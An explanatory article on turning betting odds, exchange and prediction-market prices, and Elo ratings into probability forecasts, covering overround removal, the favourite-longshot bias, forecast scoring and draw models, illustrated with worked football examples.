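# Betting odds and Elo ratings as inputs to probability forecasts, and how slowly ratings adjust

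## What odds and ratings each tell a forecaster

A probability forecast gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers should add up to 1. For a football match (association football, throughout), the outcomes are a home win, a draw and an away win. A forecaster who does not want to build a model from scratch has two ready sources: betting markets, where people risk money at stated odds, and rating systems such as Elo, which rate each competitor's strength and update the rating after every match. Most of the evidence on how the two compare comes from sport, where both are available for many of the same events and the results are clear. People now also trade on elections, company earnings and the weather.

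### How a price forms

Decimal odds give the total a winning bet returns per unit staked, including the stake. At odds of 4.00, a winning £1 bet returns £4, so a bettor breaks even if the outcome happens one time in four. The inverse of the odds is therefore a first estimate of the probability. It is usually a little high because bookmakers offer less than break-even odds. As a result, the inverse odds on all the outcomes of a match add up to more than 1, and the excess is called the overround. Removing the overround, which takes some care, gives the market-implied probability.

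In *The Balanced Book Myth*, the economist Karl Whelan argues that bookmakers set odds by estimating the probability of an outcome and adding a margin, and that they accept the risk on any single event. He rejects the popular view that they shift their odds until the money on each side balances, so that they collect a margin whoever wins. If they did, odds would measure what the public wants to bet on and would be a poor source of probabilities. His best evidence is a study by Koleman Strumpf of the records of illegal bookmakers whom the Brooklyn District Attorney prosecuted between 1995 and 2000. One of them often won or lost $100,000 in a day on about half a million dollars of bets, a much larger swing than a balanced book would produce. Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, likewise found that bookmakers on the NFL (American football) took large positions and adjusted their prices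 only slightly and rarely after announcing them.

Some bookmakers adjust faster. Whelan (2026), in *Information and Market Structure*, describes how "sharp" bookmakers set their odds. These firms have thin margins, and their customers include professional gamblers and betting syndicates. They open with a price from an internal model and accept only small bets at first, when they are least sure of it. They track each customer's results and move the odds quickly if customers with good records bet heavily on one side. As the price settles, they raise the betting limits. In effect, they pay their best customers for information by letting them win small bets. Retail bookmakers, the ones with apps and advertising, often follow the sharp prices or buy their odds from a supplier. Similar odds from twenty retail bookmakers therefore probably reflect far fewer than twenty independent opinions.

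The margin also varies between outcomes, which Whelan, in *The Economics of How Bookmakers Set Odds*, attributes to disagreement among bettors. Suppose a team has a 70% chance of winning, and bettors' estimates of that chance range from 60% to 80%. A bettor who believes 80% would accept odds of 1.25, when fair odds are 1.43, and lose 12.5% of the stake on average. A bettor who believes 60% gives the opponent a 40% chance instead of 30%, so would accept odds of 2.50, when fair odds are 3.33, and lose 25% on average. Bookmakers can therefore take a larger margin on the underdog, and they do. This produces the favourite-longshot bias, the tendency of odds to overstate the chances of unlikely outcomes relative to likely ones. Whelan and Hegarty (2026), in *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets*, found the bias in about 150,000 bets on home wins, draws and away wins in football.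 They did not find it in Asian handicap betting on the same games, a more competitive market in which one side starts with a notional lead or deficit in goals.

Customers of a betting exchange bet against each other instead of against a bookmaker. One backs an outcome and another "lays" it (bets that it will not happen), and either can post odds and wait or accept odds already on the screen. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2025) gives an example from Betfair, the largest exchange, for a match between Germany and Italy in March 2025. The best odds for backing Italy were 4.3, and a single bet of £135 would have used up everything on offer at that price. The best remaining odds would then have been 4.2, raising the inverse odds on Italy from 23.3% to 23.8% without any decision by Betfair.

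Exchange odds also need less correction than bookmakers' odds. In the Germany match, the inverse odds for backers added up to 1.007, an overround of 0.7%, though Betfair also charges winners a commission, typically 2%. Bookmakers' overround averaged 6.4% across nearly 15,000 European club matches from 2007 to 2017 (Wunderlich and Memmert, 2018, *The Betting Odds Rating System*).

Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket work much like exchanges but quote prices between $0 and $1. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* gives an example in which one user pays 60 cents for Yes, another pays 40 cents for No, and the winner collects the combined dollar. A forecaster can read the Yes price as a 60% probability.

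The probability a prediction market displays can be less reliable than it looks. Polymarket shows the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, so with buyers at $0.34 and sellers at $0.40 it shows 37%, even though nobody may have traded at that price. If the gap is wider than ten cents, it shows the last trade instead, however old that is. Prices can also move without a trade, because traders post their own offers and can withdraw them when news breaks and post new ones. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that early prediction markets often used an automatic pricing rule instead, and the price moved only when somebody bought or sold.

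A small minority of traders seems to do most to make market prices accurate. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, summarises a study of 1.7 million accounts and $13.7 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. About 3% of accounts made persistent profits and produced most of the price discovery, meaning the movement of prices towards the eventual outcome. The majority did most of the trading and added no accuracy. This fits with the sharp bookmakers' habit of watching particular customers and ignoring the rest. The choice of market also matters. According to research that *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) reviews, Kalshi's prices tend to lead Polymarket's in sport, while Polymarket's led around the 2024 US presidential election. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, found from over 300,000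 Kalshi contracts that prices become more accurate as a market nears its close. In sport, the equivalent is the closing odds, the last ones on offer before the event starts.

### The Elo update

The Elo rating comes from chess and carries the name of its inventor, Arpad Elo. A player's rating goes up after a better result than expected and down after a worse one, in proportion to the surprise:

R_new = R_old + K(S − E)

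S is the result of the match, scored as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. E is the expected score, the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. It depends only on the difference between the two sides' ratings before the match, through a formula given later. K, the K-factor, sets how many points a rating changes for a given difference between S and E.

Under the current rules of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), a player rated 2,000 has an expected score of 0.70 against one rated 1,850, a difference of 150 points. K is 20 for most established players below 2,400, so a win raises the stronger player's rating by 20 × (1 − 0.70) = 6 points, to 2,006. A draw changes it by 20 × (0.5 − 0.70) = −4 points, and a loss lowers it by 14. If the opponent has the same K, the opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. FIDE uses a K of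 40 for newcomers until they have completed 30 games, because little is known about them, and 10 for anyone whose published rating has ever reached 2,400.

FIFA has used a version of the Elo rule to rank men's national teams since 2018. It replaces the fixed K with a weight for the importance of the match, from 5 for a minor friendly to 60 for the last rounds of a World Cup. In FIFA's own example, a team with 1,300 points beats one with 1,500 in a continental qualifier, where the weight is 25, so the winner gains 17 points and the loser drops 17. The formula has no term for home advantage. A team that loses in the knock-out rounds of a major tournament keeps all its points, because FIFA wanted to protect teams that got that far. This may be fair in a ranking, but a forecaster would want the defeat to lower the team's rating.

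Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, points out that the Elo update works as a feedback rule without a probability model. FIDE and FIFA both use the term "expected score" without specifying the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. This hardly matters for ranking, but it matters for forecasting football because an expected score of 0.60 could mean 60% wins and no draws, or 45% wins and 30% draws.

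### What makes each of them move

If a team's first-choice goalkeeper breaks a wrist in training on Friday, bettors who hear of it can back the opponents that evening, and bookmakers can change their odds before anyone bets. The team's Elo rating doesn't change until after Saturday's match. It then changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual result and E is the result expected from the two teams' ratings. The same result would change the rating by the same amount if the goalkeeper had played, and even a narrow win raises it.

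The main difference between the two sources is that a plain Elo rating uses only results and changes only when one arrives, while a price can change at any time and for any reason. This remains true when ratings are published faster. In March 2026 FIFA (2026) began updating its rankings provisionally as goals are scored, with official figures at the end of each international window, but it kept the formula, so the live rankings still depend on scorelines. FIDE publishes new ratings on the first of each month, so anyone who relies on the official list has to wait longer.

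A betting price may move for a bad reason, such as a false rumour or one impatient gambler with a lot of money, and a forecaster cannot tell which from the price alone. Anyone with the list of results can retrace every movement of an Elo rating. Ratings also give a number for any pairing, including matches that no bookmaker has priced. Odds of 1.80 describe one match on one day and, as Wunderlich and Memmert note, do not translate directly into a measure of how good either team is.

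### How to score a forecast

Finding out which source forecasts better requires grading probabilities against results, because counting correct picks ignores how much probability each forecaster gave to the actual outcome. When Spain drew 0–0 with Cape Verde at the 2026 World Cup, every forecaster compared in *How Do You Grade a Forecast?* had wrongly picked Spain, but some were further off than others. The market had given Spain 89%, the draw 7% and Cape Verde 4%, while a model named PELE had given the draw 11%.

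The Brier score takes the difference between each probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others), squares it and adds up the squares. For the market's forecast and a draw:

(0.89 − 0)² + (0.07 − 1)² + (0.04 − 0)² = 0.792 + 0.865 + 0.002 = 1.66

Lower is better, and 2 is the worst possible. PELE scored 1.55.

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave the actual outcome, here −ln(0.07) = 2.66. It does not depend on how the forecaster divided the remaining 93%. It has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite score. Some football papers use logarithms to base 2, often under the name "informational loss", which makes every figure about 1.44 times larger.

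The ranked probability score accounts for the order of results, with a draw between a win and a loss, by comparing cumulative probabilities with the outcome. The market odds implied a 0.89 probability that Spain would win and a 0.96 probability that Spain would win or draw. Spain drew, so the squared errors are 0.792 and 0.002, and the score is their average, 0.40.

The same forecast under each possible result shows how the scores differ:

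| Result | Log loss | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain win | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Draw | 2.66 | 1.66 | 0.40 |
| Cape Verde win | 3.22 | 1.72 | 0.86 |

For this forecast, the Brier score penalizes a draw almost as heavily as a Cape Verde win. The ranked probability score penalizes a draw less than half as heavily as a Cape Verde win, because a draw counts as a near miss. Whether a forecaster deserves that credit is arguable. On all three scores, forecasters do best on average by stating the probabilities they really believe.

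One match is never enough to judge a forecaster, so researchers average the scores over hundreds or thousands of matches. Football is hard to predict, and good forecasters' averages tend to be close together. After 31 matches of that World Cup, the market's mean Brier score was 0.573 and that of the worst forecaster in the comparison was 0.615. Giving every outcome a probability of one third always scores 0.667.

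Calibration is a separate test of whether events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. In those 31 matches, favourites to which the market gave around a 73% chance won about that often. Teams to which the newsletter's model gave around a 76% chance won only about half the time, which suggests overconfidence, though the sample is tiny. Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Someone who gave every home team the league's long-run rate of home wins would be well calibrated, but their forecasts would not distinguish strong teams from weak ones.

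### A match to work with

The example from here on is an invented football match. The decimal odds are 1.80 for a home win, 3.70 for a draw and 4.75 for an away win. Both teams have an Elo rating of 1,700. Home advantage is worth 80 points, the value Wunderlich and Memmert used for European club football, so the rating difference D is 80 in the home team's favour. The odds also make the home team the favourite, but it is not yet clear by how much, because the three inverse odds add up to more than 1.

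## Turning betting odds into probabilities

Converting odds to probabilities involves choosing a price, inverting it, removing the overround and checking the result. Most of the research concerns removing the overround. In a fairly even match, though, the usual methods give probabilities within a percentage point of each other, and a badly chosen price can cause a larger error.

### Choosing the price

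Closing odds are the best default. In a test on Australian rules football, Matter of Stats' *Removing Vig from Bookmaker Prices* found that no method of converting opening odds produced the best estimates. A forecast made on Wednesday for a Saturday match has to use Wednesday's odds, which will probably be somewhat less accurate than the closing odds.

Trading on prediction markets continues during the game, so a forecaster should use the last price before the game starts, not the last price traded. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of basketball, baseball and ice hockey games. Between 90 and 240 minutes before the end, which includes the start of most games, ice hockey prices matched the frequency of wins almost exactly. In the last ten minutes, ice hockey contracts trading at 10 to 40 cents almost never paid out. Moshrefi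 suggests that people with losing positions were overpaying for insurance, but cannot rule out other causes, such as well-informed traders leaving the market.

Averaging over many bookmakers smooths out one firm's mistakes, but it also includes firms that are slow to move their odds or that copy them from others. The closing odds of one sharp bookmaker are probably about as good as the average. When averaging, it is better to invert the odds first. If two bookmakers offer 10 and 20 on an outsider, the average odds are 15, which imply 6.7%, but the inverse odds are 10% and 5%, which average 7.5%.

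The best available odds on each outcome are a poor basis for probabilities because they come from whichever bookmaker offers the most, which may be one that has not yet reacted to news. The inverses of these odds can add up to less than 1. *Expected Values and Variances in Bookmaker Payouts* (Cortis) shows that this allows arbitrage, where a bettor backs every outcome and makes a certain profit. A forecaster who sees such a sum should suspect that a quote is out of date.

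On exchanges and prediction markets, the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer is usually a better estimate than the last trade. Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a Kalshi contract in May 2025 on whether monthly US inflation would exceed 0.3%. The site displayed 28%, the price of the last trade. The best bid for Yes was 28 cents and the best offer was 32 cents, so the midpoint was 30%, and any estimate from 28% to 32% would have been reasonable.

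That example shows the usual signs of thin trading: a wide gap between the two prices and very little money behind the best one. Signs of a stale quote include a last trade outside the current bids and offers, or one bookmaker's odds staying still while the others move. Betting limits are visible on the bet slip. A low maximum stake often means the bookmaker is unsure of the price, and it prevents well-informed bettors from correcting it. Bürgi and colleagues left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading or a final gap of more than 20 cents. A forecaster should probably be stricter about the gap, since 20 cents leaves ten percentage points of doubt on either side of the midpoint.

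Heavy trading makes a price more current but does not guarantee that it is unbiased. On Kalshi, prices were most biased in the fifth of contracts with the least trading, but among the rest, higher volume did not clearly reduce the bias.

### Inverting the odds and removing the overround

The odds in the running example, 1.80, 3.70 and 4.75, have inverses of 0.5556, 0.2703 and 0.2105. These add up to 1.036, so the overround is 3.6%. Below, q is the inverse odds on an outcome, S is the sum of the inverse odds on all outcomes, and p is the probability.

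Proportional normalisation divides each inverse by the sum:

p = q / S

This gives 53.6% for a home win, 26.1% for a draw and 20.3% for an away win. Whelan, in *Calculating the Bookmaker's Profit Margin*, points out that this calculation gives the bookmaker's exact probabilities if the bookmaker applied the same margin to every outcome. A bettor would then lose, on average, 1 − 1/S of the stake, here 3.5%, whichever outcome they backed.

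The power method raises every inverse to the same power:

p = q^k

The forecaster tries different values of k until the probabilities add up to 1, which a spreadsheet can do quickly. An overround makes k greater than 1, which shrinks small numbers by a larger proportion than big ones. The method therefore assumes that the margin is proportionally larger for less likely outcomes. In the example, k is 1.037 and the probabilities are 54.4%, 25.8% and 19.9%.

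Shin's method comes from a model by the economist Hyun-Song Shin, in which a fraction z of the money comes from insiders who already know the result. An insider who backs a winning longshot costs the bookmaker a great deal, so the bookmaker takes a larger margin on longshots for protection. The formula is:

p = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)q²/S) − z] / [2(1 − z)]

The forecaster again finds the value of z that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here z is 0.018, which would mean that insiders placed 1.8% of the money. The probabilities are 54.2%, 25.9% and 20.0%.

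The three methods differ by less than one percentage point on this match, but by more in a lopsided market. Suppose the odds are 1.10 on one tennis player and 7.50 on the opponent. The inverse odds are 0.909 and 0.133, which add up to 1.042.

| Method | Favourite's probability | Outsider's probability | Average loss on favourite | Average loss on outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 87.2% | 12.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
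| Shin | 88.8% | 11.2% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Power | 89.8% | 10.2% | 1.2% | 23.3% |

The last two columns give the share of the stake a bettor would lose on average if the method's probabilities were right. Proportional normalisation gives the outsider 1.25 times the probability that the power method does. With two outcomes, Shin's method amounts to subtracting half of the overround from each outcome's inverse odds. Using this subtraction is an easy way to avoid a problem with some published routines for Shin's method, which divide by the number of outcomes minus 2 and so fail in a two-way market, where that number is zero.

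### The favourite-longshot bias

The best method depends on how the bookmaker spreads the margin across outcomes, and so on the strength of the favourite-longshot bias in that market. Researchers first documented the bias in horse racing in the 1940s. It also appears in tennis and in most studies of football odds. In *Estimating the Implied Probabilities in the Tennis Betting Market*, Candila and Scognamillo developed a normalisation to remove it from tennis odds.

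Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, measured this bias with odds from five bookmakers on 90,014 football matches between 2012 and 2024. They raised the inverse odds to a power β, divided each resulting value by the sum of those values, and chose the β that best fitted the match results. A β of 1 would mean no bias, but the fitted β was above 1 for every bookmaker, from 1.06 at Pinnacle, a sharp bookmaker, to 1.15 at Interwetten. With a β of 1.10, the home team in the running example would have a 55.7% chance, about two percentage points more than under proportional normalisation.

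Asian handicap odds are an alternative for football, and they seem to be free of the favourite-longshot bias. In *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, Hegarty and Whelan developed a way to convert these odds into probabilities, and the resulting forecasts were efficient. In some sports the bias is reversed. Moshrefi cites earlier studies of American baseball and ice hockey odds in which favourites were overpriced.

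On the prediction market Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues found the favourite-longshot bias in every category of contract they tested, in data up to April 2025. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. There is some evidence that the bias was weaker in 2025 than in earlier years.

The measured return on longshots at Polymarket depends on how purchases are weighted. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026 and calculated what each purchase would have earned if held to the end. Purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% when every contract had equal weight. They lost 19.3% per dollar spent, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. They gained 4.1% when related contracts were grouped into events and each event had equal weight, because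 longshots did worst in events with many contracts. The bias was clear in politics and cryptocurrency but absent in sport, which supports using Polymarket prices for sports probabilities.

For politics, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports a similar error on both platforms, with prices often too close to 50%. A correction estimated on one kind of market may therefore be wrong for another. It may also go out of date. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) treats the bias in daily temperature contracts as changing over time.

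Betting returns make the bias look worse than it is for a forecaster. If 5-cent contracts win 3% of the time, buyers lose 40% of their stake on average, but someone who reads the price as a 5% probability is off by only two percentage points. On Polymarket, the pooled error below 10 cents was about a quarter of a percentage point. Errors were larger in the middle of the range. When each contract is weighted equally, those bought at around 35 cents paid out about six points less often than their prices implied, and those at around 60 cents seven points more often.

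Researchers still disagree about the cause. One theory is that bettors cannot tell small probabilities apart and treat a 1% chance much like a 3% chance. Reade, Singleton and Brown (2020), in *Evaluating Strange Forecasts*, cite support for this from horse racing and online poker. Another is that bettors know the probabilities but pay extra for the chance of a big win. Other theories explain it by the bookmaker's behaviour. The bookmaker may be guarding against bettors with inside information, as in Shin's model, or exploiting disagreement among customers, as Whelan argues.

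Bookmakers can't fully explain the bias, because it also exists on Kalshi, where traders deal with each other. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the pattern there in a model in which traders disagree modestly and have a slight tendency to overestimate small probabilities. Fees may also contribute. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* starts from a model in which prices equal true probabilities. Adding a fee on winnings generally moves prices away from those probabilities, but a trading fee that charges both sides the same amount does not.

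The Polymarket records allowed a more direct test, because Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe could follow individual accounts, but none of the simple explanations for the bias fits well. If a group of thrill-seekers caused it, the accounts with the strongest taste for longshots should bear most of the losses. The top tenth of accounts by past taste made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value, but they lost 22.0% on them, hardly more than the 20.3% everyone else lost. Experienced accounts lost money on longshots too. The theory that people misjudge probabilities fits the middle of the price range better than the extremes, where it predicts the largest errors, and it doesn't explain why the bias is absent in sport.

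### Tests of the conversion methods

*On Determining Probability Forecasts from Betting Odds* (Štrumbelj, 2014) compared methods for converting odds from bookmakers and a betting exchange into probabilities. Shin's method gave more accurate forecasts than proportional normalisation or regression models, but its advantage shrank in larger markets. Exchange odds were not always the best source, especially when the market was small. Economists use odds to measure how uncertain the result of a match is, and *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds* (Štrumbelj, 2016) showed that different conversion methods could lead them to opposite conclusions.

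Clarke, Kovalchik and Ingram (2017), in *Adjusting Bookmaker's Odds to Allow for Overround*, tested the power method on three large sets of odds, each from a different sport. The method beat proportional normalisation in all three and matched or beat Shin's method.

Goto and colleagues have since run a much larger test on football, with the same 90,014 matches. They also proposed a method of their own, which subtracts from each inverse an amount proportional to √(1 − q), so that longshots lose more. The average log loss at three of the five bookmakers was:

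| Method | Interwetten | Bet365 | Pinnacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.00575 | 1.00372 | 1.00449 |
| Shin | 1.00477 | 1.00336 | 1.00432 |
| Power | 1.00455 | 1.00334 | 1.00431 |
| Goto and colleagues' method | 1.00449 | 1.00341 | 1.00428 |

Proportional normalisation came last everywhere, but not by much. A forecaster who gave every outcome a probability of one third would score 1.0986. At Interwetten, the odds improve on that by about 0.093 even with the worst method, and the best method adds only another 0.0013. At Pinnacle, where the bias is weakest, the choice of method changes the score by 0.0002. Such differences can be statistically significant in samples this large, but they would not be noticeable over a season.

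The formulas have done better than the theories behind them. Goto and colleagues derive their method from the idea that bookmakers want a balanced book, with the same profit whatever the result, but Whelan's evidence contradicts this. They also criticise Shin's method. In Shin's model, fewer insiders mean a smaller overround, so they argue that odds with a small overround should be less accurate, but they found no significant relationship between overround and accuracy. This is a reason to doubt that z measures insider betting, but Shin's method can still give good probabilities if it happens to divide the margin among the outcomes roughly correctly.

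Draws are an exception to the general result. All the methods that correct for the favourite-longshot bias predicted too few draws, significantly so at some bookmakers, while proportional normalisation predicted close to the actual number at all five. Draws usually have long odds, so these methods lower their probabilities as they do for other longshots, but the bias seems to be weaker for draws than for wins. Goto and colleagues suggest fitting one power for draws and another for wins, which requires plenty of past odds.

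Matter of Stats preferred its basic method to the more elaborate ones for the closing odds in its Australian football data. Proportional normalisation is fine for a fairly even match, and so is almost any other method if the overround is only 1% or 2%. For a strong favourite at a retail bookmaker, the power method is a better default. The free software package *implied*, available on R-universe, includes all of these methods, so trying several takes little effort. If their results differ by more than one or two percentage points, the forecast should probably include a range.

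### Checking the result

The probabilities should add up to the number of winners, which is 1 for a match and 2 for a market on the two teams that will qualify from a group. In the qualifying market, dividing the probabilities by their sum would make the total 1 instead of 2, halving every team's chances.

The overround is also useful for checking the odds for errors. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, collected odds on all 104 matches to compare AI forecasters with the market. The average overround was 5%. One set of odds implied a margin that no bookmaker could have intended, so they corrected it. They also compared some of their probabilities with figures from other sources. For Brazil against Japan they had 55%, 25% and 20%, and another source gave 56%, 25% and 19%. A one-point difference is reassuring, but a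 five-point gap would suggest a typing error, outdated odds or odds on a different question.

In knock-out football, home, draw and away bets normally settle on the score after 90 minutes. A team with a 55% chance of winning in 90 minutes therefore has a more than 55% chance of going through, since it may also win in extra time or on penalties. Odds on qualification are a better source for forecasting which team goes through.

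A single match result is a poor test of whether the odds were accurate, and even results from a whole tournament can mislead. At that World Cup, favourites with an implied probability of about 48% won 62% of the time, and those with about 62% won 78%. These figures come from only a few dozen matches, so they are weak evidence for adjusting forecasts to correct a large bias.

### Why tournament winners need more care

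A market on the winner of a tournament has many outcomes, most of them unlikely, so errors in dividing the bookmaker's margin among them matter much more. Markets on exact football scores have the same problem. Reade, Singleton and Vaughan Williams (2020), in *Betting markets for English Premier League results and scorelines*, averaged odds from 51 bookmakers and an exchange over two seasons. The overround was about 4% on results and 12% on exact scores. They found a clear favourite-longshot bias in the odds on exact scores, which overstated the chances of rare scores such as 4–4, but generally none in the odds on results.

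An invented tournament with 32 teams shows the effect. The inverse odds add up to 1.22:

| Odds | Number of teams | Inverse odds, each | Proportional, each | Power method, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 1 | 20.0% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
| 6.00 | 1 | 16.7% | 13.6% | 14.5% |
| 8.00 | 2 | 12.5% | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| 15.00 | 4 | 6.7% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 34.00 | 8 | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| 151.00 | 16 | 0.66% | 0.54% | 0.45% |

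The inverse odds alone would overstate the favourite's chance by two to four percentage points. The sixteen weakest teams have a combined chance of 8.7% under proportional normalisation and 7.2% under the power method. Leaving them out because each has a negligible chance would make the other teams' chances too high.

Winning a tournament requires several wins in a row, and bets on a series of results tend to be expensive. Moshrefi found that Kalshi's parlays, which pay only if several outcomes all happen, cost more than the product of the prices of their parts. The excess grew with the number of parts, even when the individual prices were accurate. A market on a tournament winner isn't a parlay, but its odds may still be inaccurate when the odds on single matches are accurate.

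Time also matters, because a bet on the winner can tie up money for months. Bürgi and colleagues describe earlier research that found longshots on InTrade, a prediction market, were too expensive and favourites too cheap well before a market closed, but not near the end. The delay may explain this, since a trader who is sure that a contract will pay $1 next year might still refuse to pay 98 cents for it today.

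Kalshi's prices also could not reflect chances below 1%, because they went no lower than 1 cent in the period Bürgi and colleagues studied. A team with a 0.2% chance of winning would have traded at five times its probability or not at all. With sixteen such teams at 1 cent each, the prices would sum to about 13 points more than if each team traded at its probability.

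## Turning a rating difference into a win probability

The Elo formula turns a rating difference into an expected score. In tennis, which has no draws, the expected score is the probability of winning. In football, a forecaster also has to decide how much of that score comes from draws. The formula treats the ratings as exact, but they are estimates, so its probabilities are often too confident.

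### From strengths to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a positive strength s. The chance that i beats j is i's share of the two strengths:

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A player with a strength of 3 beats a player with a strength of 1 three times in four. Doubling every strength changes nothing, because only the ratio matters. Elo ratings put these strengths on a logarithmic scale, with s = 10^(R/400). Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by s_i gives the usual Elo formula:

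E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If D is the rating difference, the odds in favour of the stronger side are 10^(D/400) to 1, so they double about every 120 points and reach 10 to 1 at 400 points.

| Rating difference | Expected score, logistic formula | Expected score, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 63.8% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 92.1% |
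| 600 | 96.9% | 98.3% |

The 400 in the formula is a convention, and some rating systems use a different number. FIFA divides by 600, so a 200-point lead in its ranking means an expected score of 68%, not 76%. It helps to check which number a rating site uses before putting its ratings into the formula.

### The normal curve and the logistic curve

The last column of the table shows Elo's original version. It assumes that a player's performance varies from game to game, following a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 200 points, and that the better performance wins. The difference between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 points, so E is the share of a standard normal curve below D/283. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had used a similar model for comparisons in the 1920s. Elo also worked through a logistic version in *The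 Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), and most rating systems now use that version. FIDE's official table still matches the normal curve.

The normal and logistic curves differ by less than one percentage point up to a rating difference of about 350 points. *Predicting outcomes for games of skill* (Moreland and Superdock, 2018), which applies the normal curve to the NFL, calls the difference negligible for its purposes. The choice of curve matters more in extreme mismatches. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports a count by the chess statistician Jeff Sonas of 199 games between players rated 2,600 to 2,799 and opponents rated below 2,000. The stronger players scored 192 points, or 96.5%. Every gap was over 600 points, so the normal curve would have predicted at least 98.3% and the logistic at least 96.9%. This small sample favours the logistic curve, which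 gives the weaker player a better chance at such large gaps.

The logistic curve also has a theoretical advantage. Maximum-likelihood estimation chooses the ratings that would have given the highest probability to the results that actually happened. For one match without draws, the logarithm of that probability is:

S ln(E) + (1 − S) ln(1 − E)

Király and Qian (2017), in *Modelling Competitive Sports*, differentiate the log-likelihood of the result with respect to the first player's rating and get S − E, times a constant that depends on the scale. Changing the rating by K(S − E) is therefore a small step, with its size set by K, in the direction that makes the result more probable. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model one match at a time gives the same update.

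Szczecinski proves that only the logistic curve has this property. With the normal curve, the slope contains an extra factor that grows with the rating difference. At 400 points, this factor is about 27% larger than between equally rated opponents, so the plain Elo update reacts less to results of mismatched games than maximum likelihood would. He does not think the discrepancy matters much in practice, since taking one step per match is already an approximation.

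### Adding home advantage

Home advantage enters the formula as extra points for the home side:

D = home rating − away rating + H

In the running example both teams have 1,700 points and H is 80, so D is 80. Then 10^(−80/400) is 0.631, and E is 1/1.631, or 61.3%. With the H of 100 that Eloratings.net uses for national football teams, E would be 64.0%.

A forecaster can estimate H from a league's results. If home teams win 45% of matches and draw 26%, their average score is 58%, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points. This works in a league because every team plays both home and away, so home teams are on average no stronger than their visitors.

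The advantage may depend on the level of play. In chess, White moves first and has a small edge. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) found from 7.7 million rated games that this edge was worth 19 rating points when the players' average rating was 1,800 and 36 points when it was 2,400.

### Splitting the expected score into win, draw and loss

The 61.3% is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) points out that counting a draw as half a win does not show how to predict draws.

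The quickest solution is to assume a draw rate and subtract half of it from each team's expected score. With 26% draws, the home team's chance of winning is 61.3 − 13 = 48.3%, and the away team's is 25.7%. This is adequate for fairly even matches, but it ignores the fact that draws become rarer as the rating gap widens, so at a difference of 400 points it gives the weaker team an impossible −3.9% chance of winning.

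Davidson's model, published in 1970, adds draws to the Bradley-Terry model with one extra parameter, ν:

P(i wins) = s_i / (s_i + s_j + ν√(s_i s_j))

P(draw) = ν√(s_i s_j) / (s_i + s_j + ν√(s_i s_j))

When ν is 0, there are no draws and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two equal sides draw with probability ν/(2 + ν), so they draw 26% of the time when ν is 0.70.

Elo ratings need a different scale in this model. With s = 10^(R/400), the home team's expected score would be only 58.4%, because allowing for draws flattens the expected-score curve. Szczecinski's approximate correction divides the 400 by 1 + ν/2, giving 296 here. The home team's strength, including home advantage, is then 10^(80/296) = 1.86 times the away team's. The forecast is 48.7% for a home win, 25.1% for a draw and 26.2% for an away win, and the expected score is again 61.3%.

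The ordered logit starts from a hidden difference in performance on the day. A large enough difference in either team's favour produces a win, and anything in between produces a draw. With Λ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the formulas are:

P(home win) = Λ(bD − t)

P(away win) = Λ(−bD − t)

P(draw) = 1 − P(home win) − P(away win)

The threshold t controls how common draws are, and b controls how much a rating point matters. Ordered regression software estimates both from past matches, usually with a separate threshold for each side so that home advantage doesn't have to be set in advance. For a 26% draw rate between equally rated teams and the usual Elo slope, t is 0.532 and b is 0.00617.

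| Method | Home / draw / away, D = 80 | Home / draw / away, D = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 48.3% / 26.0% / 25.7% | 77.9% / 26.0% / −3.9% |
| Davidson | 48.7% / 25.1% / 26.2% | 83.8% / 12.4% / 3.7% |
| Ordered logit | 49.0% / 24.6% / 26.4% | 87.4% / 7.9% / 4.7% |

The choice between Davidson's model and the ordered logit hardly matters for the running example. When one side is a heavy favourite, though, Davidson's model predicts over one and a half times as many draws, and only past results from the same competition can show which model is more accurate.

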